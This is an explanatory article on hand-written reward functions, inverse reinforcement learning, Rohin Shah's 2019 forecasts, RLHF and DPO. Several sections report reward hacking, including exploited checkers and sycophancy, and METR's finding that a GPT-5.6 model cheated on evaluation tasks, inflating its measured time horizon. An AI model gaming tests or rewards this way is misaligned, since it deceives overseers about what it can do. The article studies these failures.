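# Specifying what AI systems should do: the limits of hand-written reward functions and the practical state of inverse reinforcement learning

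## What are reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a situation an AI system reaches, an action it takes or a piece of work it finishes. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems, largely by trial and error, to maximise the total of those numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

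Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of inverse reinforcement learning in 1964 as "inverse optimal control", according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Machine-learning accounts usually begin with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning work with a parallel tradition in economics. Economists mostly infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a change in policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a system.

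Some tasks don't need inverse reinforcement learning because their reward function is easy to write by hand. In chess, an example from Rawat and Rust, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that learned from that rule by playing against themselves now beat the best human players. Nobody has a ready formula like that for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

### The pieces, on a road map

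Take a navigation app that has to get a driver from home to an office across a river. The motorway bridge takes 20 minutes and charges a £3 toll. The old bridge takes 26 minutes and is free. Researchers would describe this as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in which each choice affects the choices that come after it. An MDP has these parts:

- *States*, the situations that can arise. For the app, a state is the stretch of road the car is on. The Google Maps researchers worked with about 200 million of them.
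- *Actions*, the choices open in a state, here the turns available at the next junction.
- *Transitions*, the rule for where an action leads. On a map this is close to certain. If the old bridge lifts for boats one time in ten, though, the same turn leads to a clear road with probability 0.9 and a queue with probability 0.1.
- *Rewards*, a number for each action in each state. For driving, the rewards are normally costs with a minus sign in front: −1 for every minute, say, and something for every pound of toll.

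("Markov" refers to an assumption: what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the car got there.)

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or the probability of taking each action. Because it covers every state, a navigation app can still give directions after the driver misses an exit. A *planner* takes a model of the world (the states, actions and transitions) and a reward function, and returns a policy that scores well over the whole journey. The route may therefore start with a slow mile to reach a fast road later. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that state onwards. Many versions of the model also use a discount factor, which gives less weight to rewards further in the future.

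On a road network, the planner can be a standard shortest-path algorithm. When nobody can write down how each action changes the state, reinforcement learning can take the planner's place and learn by trial and error which actions to take.

Even here, the choice of reward can change the planner's route when the roads stay the same. If a pound of toll counts the same as a minute of driving, the motorway scores −23 and the old bridge −26, so the planner picks the motorway. If a pound counts as three minutes, the motorway drops to −29 and the planner picks the old bridge.

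### Running it backwards

IRL reverses the forward problem of going from reward to behaviour by inferring the reward from the behaviour. Suppose the app has a record of a driver who took the old bridge, and its designers want to know what that driver cares about. If only minutes and tolls matter, and the driver chose well, then saving the £3 toll must have mattered more to the driver than saving six minutes. The driver therefore values a pound more than two minutes.

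The example also shows why inferring a reward is difficult. One trip gives only a lower bound, not an exact figure. The driver may also have had reasons unrelated to tolls, such as liking the view from the old bridge, hating lorries or never having heard of the motorway. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every route equally good. More trips help, especially those where the toll-free road is not the scenic one. But data alone cannot identify a single reward function, so IRL methods have to add an assumption that picks one from the set.

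### Why not copy the driver?

The obvious alternative to IRL is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and learns the policy directly from examples. If drivers heading for the office turn left at a junction, the system learns to turn left there when heading for the office. Researchers use the term "imitation learning" in different ways. Rawat and Rust reserve it for direct copying and contrast it with IRL, while *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats cloning and IRL as two forms of it. The broader sense is more useful, because many people who use IRL only want to imitate the demonstrated behaviour well.

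The argument for learning a reward function rather than learning a policy directly is that the reward still applies when the situation changes. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In navigation, for example, every new destination calls for a new policy. For a small town with 1,000 stretches of road and three turns at the end of each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 numbers, whatever the destination. A table of policies needs 3,000 numbers for each of the 1,000 possible destinations, or three million. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the reward of every road could also be computed once and stored, leaving a fast search to find the route for each request, whereas a learned policy would have had to run at every step of every route.

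Economists want the same property for a different reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so a model that only summarises how Danes buy cars has almost no data for predicting the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe 2022 work in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish buyers value and then computed how they would behave under untried tax rates.

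Cloning takes less computation than IRL because it needs no planner, whereas most IRL algorithms have to solve an entire reinforcement learning problem for each small adjustment to the reward. A reward learned through IRL also transfers to new settings only if it is the right one. Suppose the designers conclude that the driver takes the old bridge because he hates tolls, when in fact he likes the view. The app would recommend the same route to the office under either explanation, but in a city where the scenic road has the toll, it would send him the wrong way.

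### When the driver makes mistakes

Behavioural cloning copies everything a driver does, including mistakes. IRL can in principle avoid this by inferring what the driver was trying to do and then using a better planner to do it, but only if the method can distinguish mistakes from preferences.

IRL usually assumes that the person is either optimal or *Boltzmann rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes, with worse mistakes less likely. (Formally, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value.) But real mistakes are often systematic. For example, a driver might take the motorway at five every Friday and get stuck in the same jam each time because they misjudge the traffic. A method that allows only for random mistakes can hardly explain this pattern, so it would infer that the driver likes something about the motorway on Fridays and recommend the route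 through the jam.

One remedy is a *bias model*, an explicit account of how the person departs from the best action, such as by underestimating delays or caring too much about the next five minutes. But somebody has to choose the model and may choose wrongly. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and three co-authors tried to learn the biases from data instead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019), they trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planner, biases included, and then worked backward through the network to infer the reward. This requires a *differentiable planner*, one through which a computer can calculate how a small change in the reward would alter the resulting policy. On simulated people in small grid worlds, learning the biases helped somewhat, but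 the gain was smaller than the loss caused by the differentiable planner's inaccuracy.

### Shah's five claims

In July 2019 Shah published a short post about that paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. CHAI announced it in a news item, *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”* (2019). Most of the post summarises the work, but near the end Shah turned to what it might mean for AI systems in the near term. The passage is brief and contains five claims:

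1. People will need better ways than reward functions to tell near-term AI systems what behaviour they want.
2. IRL is probably the leading example of such a way.
3. The paper's algorithms need much better differentiable planners before they can match existing algorithms, so they may not be useful for some time.
4. For the near term, it is probably better to assume a specific bias model than to learn the biases.
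5. These methods are about as likely to see near-term use as the average paper, "which is to say, not very likely".

Shah's remarks about planners, bias models and the odds of use all concern methods that *learn a person's biases*, not IRL as a whole. Ordinary IRL, which assumes a more or less rational person, is among the "existing algorithms" that those methods had yet to match. So someone could accept everything Shah wrote about bias learning and still expect ordinary IRL to be in wide use within a year or two.

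The introduction to Shah's talk *What's been happening in AI alignment* gives his main research subject at the time as specifying good behaviour "in ways other than reward functions". It is odd to offer IRL as an alternative to reward functions, because IRL produces one. Shah probably meant *hand-written* reward functions. Under IRL the system still maximises a reward, but the reward comes from observed behaviour instead of a programmer's formula.

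The five claims are loose forecasts. Shah set no date for "near term" and no measure of "leading", and a method would have to do very well to refute the prediction that it will fare like an average paper. Still, any reasonable "near term" has passed after seven years, so the following sections compare the claims with what happened in that time.

### All of a person's values, or enough for the task

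How well IRL does on such a test depends on what it is meant to achieve, and Shah drew a distinction on this point that matters for what follows.

*Ambitious value learning* aims to infer everything that people care about, in a form that a far more capable system could optimise without going wrong. Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* presents it as a candidate solution to what he calls the specification problem, which is to *define* the behaviour we would want from an AI system, leaving aside how anyone would compute it. For the sake of argument, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data from observing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there. Even with these assumptions, he thought the project was difficult and probably the wrong goal. To do better than people do themselves, a system needs a good model of their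 mistakes, and a wrong model leads it to infer the wrong values.

*Narrow value learning* aims to produce behaviour that people want within some domain, without guaranteeing good behaviour far outside it. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had used the phrase a little differently, for learning a person's instrumental goals.) Narrowness ranges from a program that learns which food someone likes to one that works out a person's life goals and helps to achieve them, which is hardly narrow at all. Shah considered nearly all existing work on IRL narrow in its aims, and much of it aims only to match the people it learns from.

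For the navigation app, the narrow problem is to work out which bridge this driver would be glad to have taken. The ambitious version includes whether the driver should be commuting to that office at all. An app can be excellent at solving the narrow problem without being any help with the larger one.

Shah did the work more than a year before the post appeared, when he believed that ambitious value learning was the only option. By July 2019 he was no longer very hopeful about it and thought the paper was more relevant to narrow value learning. The five claims belong to that narrower discussion, so the fair standard for them is whether IRL conveys enough about a task for a system to do it well, not whether it can recover the whole of human values.

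In December 2020 Shah went further in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He still supported the general idea of systems that infer what people want as part of helping them. For example, he imagined an AI system designing a city by reading books on urban planning, studying what earlier planners had done, surveying the future residents and checking its plans with the person in charge. Filan suggested that perhaps a fifth of this would be watching people attempt the task and inferring their goal, which is the part that resembles IRL. Shah replied that he had been imagining much less.

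## Why are hand-written reward functions not enough?

The first of Shah's five claims was that people would need better ways than reward functions to tell AI systems what they want. Most of the evidence for it comes from *reward hacking*, where a system scores highly on the stated reward in a way its designers did not want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a more formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. The true reward is whatever the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. By this definition, most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree.

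DeepMind (2020) traced reward hacking to a badly specified task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. Better algorithms therefore won't cure the problem, and they may make it worse, because a stronger optimiser can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

### How the formula and the goal come apart

The goal is often hard to measure, so designers reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a drone earns reward for giving people on the ground network coverage, and it learns to hover near them while its battery runs dangerously low. Coverage is a reasonable measure of the drone's usefulness only while the drone can stay in the air. Learned rewards can have the same problem. If a learned reward gives longer explanations higher scores, a language model trained on it will write long explanations.

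Even if designers could measure everything that matters, they would still have to combine it into a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists some of what a driving reward might need to cover: progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. There is no agreed way to trade these off against each other, so designers guess the weights.

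A guess that looks sensible can be badly wrong. Take a 10 km trip on which a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a collision:

- If it completes the trip, it scores 10.
- If it stays parked, it scores 0.
- If it crashes halfway, it scores 5 − 3 = 2.

A car that crashes on every trip therefore scores better than one that never leaves the garage, so training would favour the policy that crashes if those were the only two options.

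Raising the penalty to 6 lowers the score for a crash to −1, but it still rewards dangerous driving. If the car arrives with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected score is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1. This is higher than the score of 0 for staying parked whenever *p* is above 1/11, so a car that maximizes its expected score would set out even if it crashed on nine trips out of ten.

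The total score is the number of kilometres driven minus the penalty times the number of collisions, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more kilometres per collision than the penalty. With a penalty of 6, a car that crashes about every 7 km still scores higher than a parked one. If people wanted at least 500,000 km between collisions, the penalty would have to be at least 500,000, and few people would think to set it that high when each kilometre earns 1 point.

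Designers also add rewards that are only meant as hints. A car rewarded only at the end of a long drive has little to learn from at first, because most early attempts never get there. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to success. But if the car gets a point for each kilometre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away, it can drive in circles, collect points on the half of each lap that brings it closer, and score more than a car that arrives.

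In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the destination in kilometres. The shaped reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *r* is the original reward and γ is the discount factor. Ignoring the discount, a move from 8 km away to 7 km away earns an extra point and the move back costs a point, so driving in circles gains nothing. In an endless task with discounting, the added terms cancel along any path except for one that depends on the starting state. Since no policy can change where it started, the hint cannot change which policy is best. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved something a little stronger for that case: this kind of shaping preserves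 the whole ranking of behaviours, provided they all start from the same distribution of states.

A reward can also work where its designers tried it and fail elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward is based on a program that recognises types of terrain. The robot then meets lava, which is new to the program. The program's output is meaningless, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. The designer would have penalised lava heavily if she had thought of it. Similarly, a reward that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another.

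### Eight checks on published driving rewards

These failures would matter less if experts routinely avoided them. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers. They then applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a real problem, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

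| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied closely offered a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A drive that people think worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving outscores parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
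| Learnable loopholes | The trained car behaves badly because the reward encourages it | No catastrophic case, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters has no term in the reward | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | An example, but no tally |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the car behaved | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
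| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 failed |

The second check compares a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked, as in the example above. Knox and colleagues could run it on nine of the ten rewards. For the third check, they worked out how many kilometres per collision would make driving and parking equally good under each reward, and compared the answers with accident figures for American drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still score better by driving than by parking. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.) The human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, but unreported minor collisions can hardly explain a gap of that size.

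One reason to keep the penalty low is that a beginner crashes constantly. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that it is not safe to drive, stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they would instead start training from a better policy, or raise the penalty during training until it reaches its true value, so that the leniency is explicitly temporary. Otherwise, a penalty chosen to help a beginner learn remains part of the definition of good driving.

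The rewards in the papers they examined plainly mixed hints with goals. Some rewards encouraged cars to overtake, and others to stay in lane or near its centre. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied closely separated the hints from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using hints. The mild loophole in the table comes from one of those two, the racing game, where the car missed the best racing line partly because its reward kept it near the middle of the track.

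Most of the researchers judged their trained cars by separate measures, such as how often they crashed, and used the reward only to get learning started, so the survey doesn't show that they were about to put dangerous cars on the road. The sample is also small, and Knox and colleagues call their judgement about missing attributes highly subjective. Still, the survey is good evidence that although everyone in the field agrees crashing is bad, specialists do not write rewards that reflect this.

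### Adjust it until it works

All eight teams that described their process to Knox started with a formula and adjusted it until the car drove acceptably. This probably explains why the survey found no spectacular loopholes, since anyone who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward. But the resulting reward is known to work only with the algorithm, settings and test roads its designers used.

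Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested how much that matters. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then ran experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a tiny simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this world has just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An obviously correct one gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

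The team trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and trained them again. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 rewards. One of those rewards gave an average total of 232,055 steps without hunger under one standard algorithm and 107 steps under another.

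Then Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. Some were arguably not experts, since the group included 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates, but all had worked with reinforcement learning or studied it in depth. Every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward, but 97% of the participants still added hints.

83% of the final rewards made the right policy optimal when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Over half of the participants therefore wrote a reward that failed to describe the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least for neighbouring corners, 15 had overfitted, meaning that they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least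 one of three standard algorithms.

The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Under this reward, a hungry agent's best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever, because it collects 0.3 at every step with no risk of thirst. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

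It's a toy world, and nobody had more than an hour. A professional with a month would presumably do better, but professionals work on tasks with far more than four numbers, usually without a correct answer to compare against.

### Measuring the mismatch

Researchers have since tried to give designers a warning before they train anything. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's judgement. The person compares pairs of behaviours and says which is better. A program then calculates the total reward of each behaviour and counts the pairs on which the reward agrees with the person (*P*) and disagrees (*Q*). If there are no ties,

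TAC = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*),

so 1 is complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. (With ties, the denominator becomes √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)), where *X* counts pairs tied only under the reward and *Y* pairs tied only in the person's judgement.)

Their example is again a car. A safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected score of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked, although most people would rather stay at home than take a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The reward ranks the other five of the six possible pairs as they would, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The example also shows a weakness of TAC, which counts disagreements without weighing how serious they are. The one disagreement here is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing,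 but it counts the same as any other.

In a 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a task called Hungry Thirsty. Without TAC, a score based on an expert ranking, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. With TAC, they picked correctly 93% of the time and found the work easier. However, the expert ranking came from the task's true measure of success, which doesn't exist for the tasks where designers most need help.

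Choosing between two rewards is also much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates a harder problem, Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The researchers supplied the reward's eight terms, which they assumed were enough to describe the task, so the participants only had to find the weights. Everyone could watch 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's judgment of each pair, and see the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw their TAC.

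Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and the groups were tiny. The second group's average and standard error, both 0.20, are consistent with one participant finding weights that nearly always worked and the other four finding weights that never did. Both groups made many adjustments to the weights to get these results, averaging 44 with TAC and 50 without.

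The help is probably real, but the baseline result is at least as informative. Even with the right reward terms, an expert's opinions and immediate feedback, trained practitioners mostly failed to land a simulated spacecraft. Muslimani and colleagues later learned the weights from people's preferences instead. Asking a language model to write the reward is not a reliable solution either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) found that even an extremely detailed description of the goal often failed to produce a well-aligned reward function.

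### When a program can check the answer

Anyone defending Shah's first claim must also explain a large success of hand-written rewards. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, and it has driven much of their recent progress in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the program against tests. Each attempt gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed.

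This reward function is crude and hand-written, but it works because it avoids most of the problems described so far. If the goal is the right answer to an equation, the checker measures that directly, so there is no need to reward a stand-in such as tidy working. With only one thing to measure, nobody has to guess weights. The reward also contains no advice about how to reach the answer. The standard textbooks recommend leaving such advice out, but 13 of Knox's 19 driving papers included it.

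Designers add hints because a beginner almost never succeeds without them, but by the time this training starts, language models have already learned from huge amounts of human text, including worked solutions. If a model solves a problem one time in 20, 60 attempts will give it about three successes to learn from, whereas a robot that starts with random movements might never put a cup on a shelf.

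*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, concluded that the most dependable rewards for software are based on running the code. It found that other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution or people's preferences, are more useful as hints when few attempts pass than as substitutes for correctness.

Shah's claim was therefore too strong as a general statement. Where a program can check for success, a hand-written reward can produce a very capable system. But the approach has limits even in mathematics and code. Tests check a program on only some inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, leak passwords or be impossible to maintain. It can even be just a list of the tests' expected outputs. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, and a checker that tests only the number will reward the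 wrong argument too.

Outside those fields, there is often no automatic test to run. No program can reliably score a clean table, an essay or a city plan as 1 or 0, and checking that a car reached its destination would miss that the drive terrified its passengers. For such tasks, developers use people's preferences or written marking guides, which again rely on stand-ins and weights.

### Gaming the reward and gaming the test

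Checkers also have loopholes. If a model exploits one during training, the reward reinforces the exploit, and the finished model is more likely to repeat it. Exploiting a loophole in a test after training doesn't change the model, but it misleads people about what the model can do.

*SpecRL* (2026) shows how easily a loophole can get into a training reward. It trains language models to write formal statements of what a piece of code guarantees, and a verification program checks whether the code satisfies them. But a model can also write a guarantee that amounts to "true is true", which every program satisfies. This empty statement passes the check and can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 0 to empty guarantees, and to attempts that altered the code or added assumptions to get round the check. This was a precaution, so it doesn't show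 how often a model would have cheated without it. But people still had to anticipate the loopholes and close them by hand, even though verification is about as strict as automatic checking gets.

Sometimes the same formula serves as both reward and test. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) trained robots on rewards written by language models and used the hand-written ones to score the results. Some of the methods also used those scores to choose between rewards, so the score was not purely a test. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward, and the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

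To check that the reward formula was at fault, not the training, the researchers scripted two behaviours. Robots that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as high as the trained ones. In another set of tasks, a simulated care robot got a good score for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Only two people, both study authors, did the rating, but two are enough to judge that a robot rocking in place isn't walking.

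The clearest recent case of a gamed test comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In June it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. It usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. With the cheating attempts counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

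Leaving those attempts out didn't settle the matter. R&D World reported that this gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400, because it also threw away the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The highest would have been doubtful even without cheating: only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it came out.)

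METR's finding comes from a test and doesn't establish why Sol behaves this way, though training on rewards with loopholes is one plausible cause. METR had to identify the cheating before it could score it, and a training run that relies on an automatic checker has the same problem at a much larger scale. Training rewards every exploit the checker misses, which makes further exploits more likely.

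## What other ways are there to tell a system what is wanted?

When no program can check the work, people can instead convey what they want by comparing two results, ranking several attempts, doing the task themselves or describing it in words. Each method is an alternative to IRL, and each requires something different from people.

### Comparing two answers

It is easier to say which of two essays is better than to write a good one, or to decide whether an essay deserves 71 or 74 out of 100. The usual way to turn such verdicts into a reward function is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

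*P*(A over B) = exp *r*(A) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, the same as if they scored 102 and 101. If A leads by 3, its chance is 95%.

Researchers use the formula in reverse to calculate scores from people's preferences. If 80% of people prefer A to B, A's score must be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. If 80% also prefer B to C, A's score is 2.77 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 94% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody compared them. When researchers replace the list of scores with a neural network, the same method can score answers that nobody has seen.

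*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies this to language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. In one example, a student has to write to a professor about a late assignment. People prefer an apology with a new deadline to "Just say you were busy".
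3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model produced in step 1.

The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would be its original probability times exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards were one point apart, the better answer would end up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β at 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.1.

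With a small β, training therefore relies heavily on the reward model, which only imperfectly copies people's judgement. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as one way language models exploit these rewards, and the penalty as one defence.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single set of scores can explain everybody's choices, and sometimes no such set exists. Suppose three people rank a short answer, a thorough one and a funny one:

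- The first prefers funny, then short, then thorough.
- The second prefers thorough, then funny, then short.
- The third prefers short, then thorough, then funny.

Suppose two out of three people prefer a short answer to a thorough one, two out of three prefer the thorough answer to a funny one, and two out of three prefer the funny answer to the short one. The best a reward model can do is give all three answers the same score, which records none of these preferences. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, models people's choices between answers directly and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat. In a summarisation test that Zeng and colleagues cite, it won about 60% of comparisons against a model trained with RLHF, but the optimisation is harder.

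A variant of RLHF that takes less compute, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The model doesn't have to generate any answers during training, so DPO can go wrong where the comparisons are sparse. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. A model can satisfy DPO's formula perfectly by shifting most of its probability to a third answer, which nobody judged and the original model never gave. In one test judged by GPT-4, a model trained with an explicit reward beat a model trained with DPO 42% of the time, lost 30% of the time, and tied the rest.

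### Is RLHF a kind of IRL?

IRL and RLHF both infer a reward from human choices, and they use nearly the same formula to do it. A Boltzmann-rational driver with three routes to the office, worth 2, 1 and 0, takes them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a researcher shows the driver only the first two routes and asks which is better, and the driver answers by the same rule, the first route wins 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability for scores of 2 and 1. Zeng and colleagues therefore call RLHF a special case of IRL in which the person has only two options.

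If RLHF counts as IRL, Shah's second claim, that IRL was probably the leading alternative to reward functions, was a very good call. But researchers often keep the two apart. For example, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) treats learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences as separate lines of work, and uses the name IRL only for the first. On this narrower and more common meaning, RLHF was a competitor to IRL, and it became the dominant method. Learning from human comparisons wasn't new in 2019, since Paul Christiano and colleagues had used it to train game-playing programs in 2017.

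There are also practical reasons to distinguish them. To work out how likely a driver was to take a particular route, IRL has to weigh it against every other route the driver could have taken, which normally requires a planner and a model of the road network. A comparison involves only two routes, so learning the reward becomes an ordinary classification problem. The poor planners that held back Shah's algorithms don't affect this step, though the system still needs reinforcement learning or a planner afterwards to act on the reward.

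The two methods also depend on different human abilities, because demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, while comparing attempts only requires judging them. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter can tell a smooth flight from a crash, and a driver who always misjudges the Friday traffic may still recognise the better of two finished trips. But people have to take time to make comparisons, whereas drivers leave a record of their trips without any extra work.

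A record of behaviour covers only what people happened to do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop, or they care but were too busy with the cup. In the paper's formula, the effect of each consideration on behaviour depends on its importance multiplied by the person's attention to it. A consideration that is ten times as important but gets a tenth of the attention has exactly the same effect, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't show whether the person cares about the laptop.

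Their remedy is to have the robot ask for new demonstrations. It looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and that a language model rates as relevant to the task, then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". But the person has already found those features hard to demonstrate, so a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps its estimates for the features the person attended to and discards those for the neglected ones. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features.

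In simulation, discarding those guesses improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the person answered only a few questions. The simulated person behaved exactly as the method assumes, which makes good results easier to get. But in a study with real users, both the new starting point and the explanations of what to look at significantly improved the learned reward. For a robot whose owner is present, a few demonstrations followed by a few well-chosen questions look better than either IRL or comparisons alone.

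### Ranking whole attempts

Shah himself had doubts about learning people's biases. He expected that giving the system more information would work better in practice, and cited T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) as an example.

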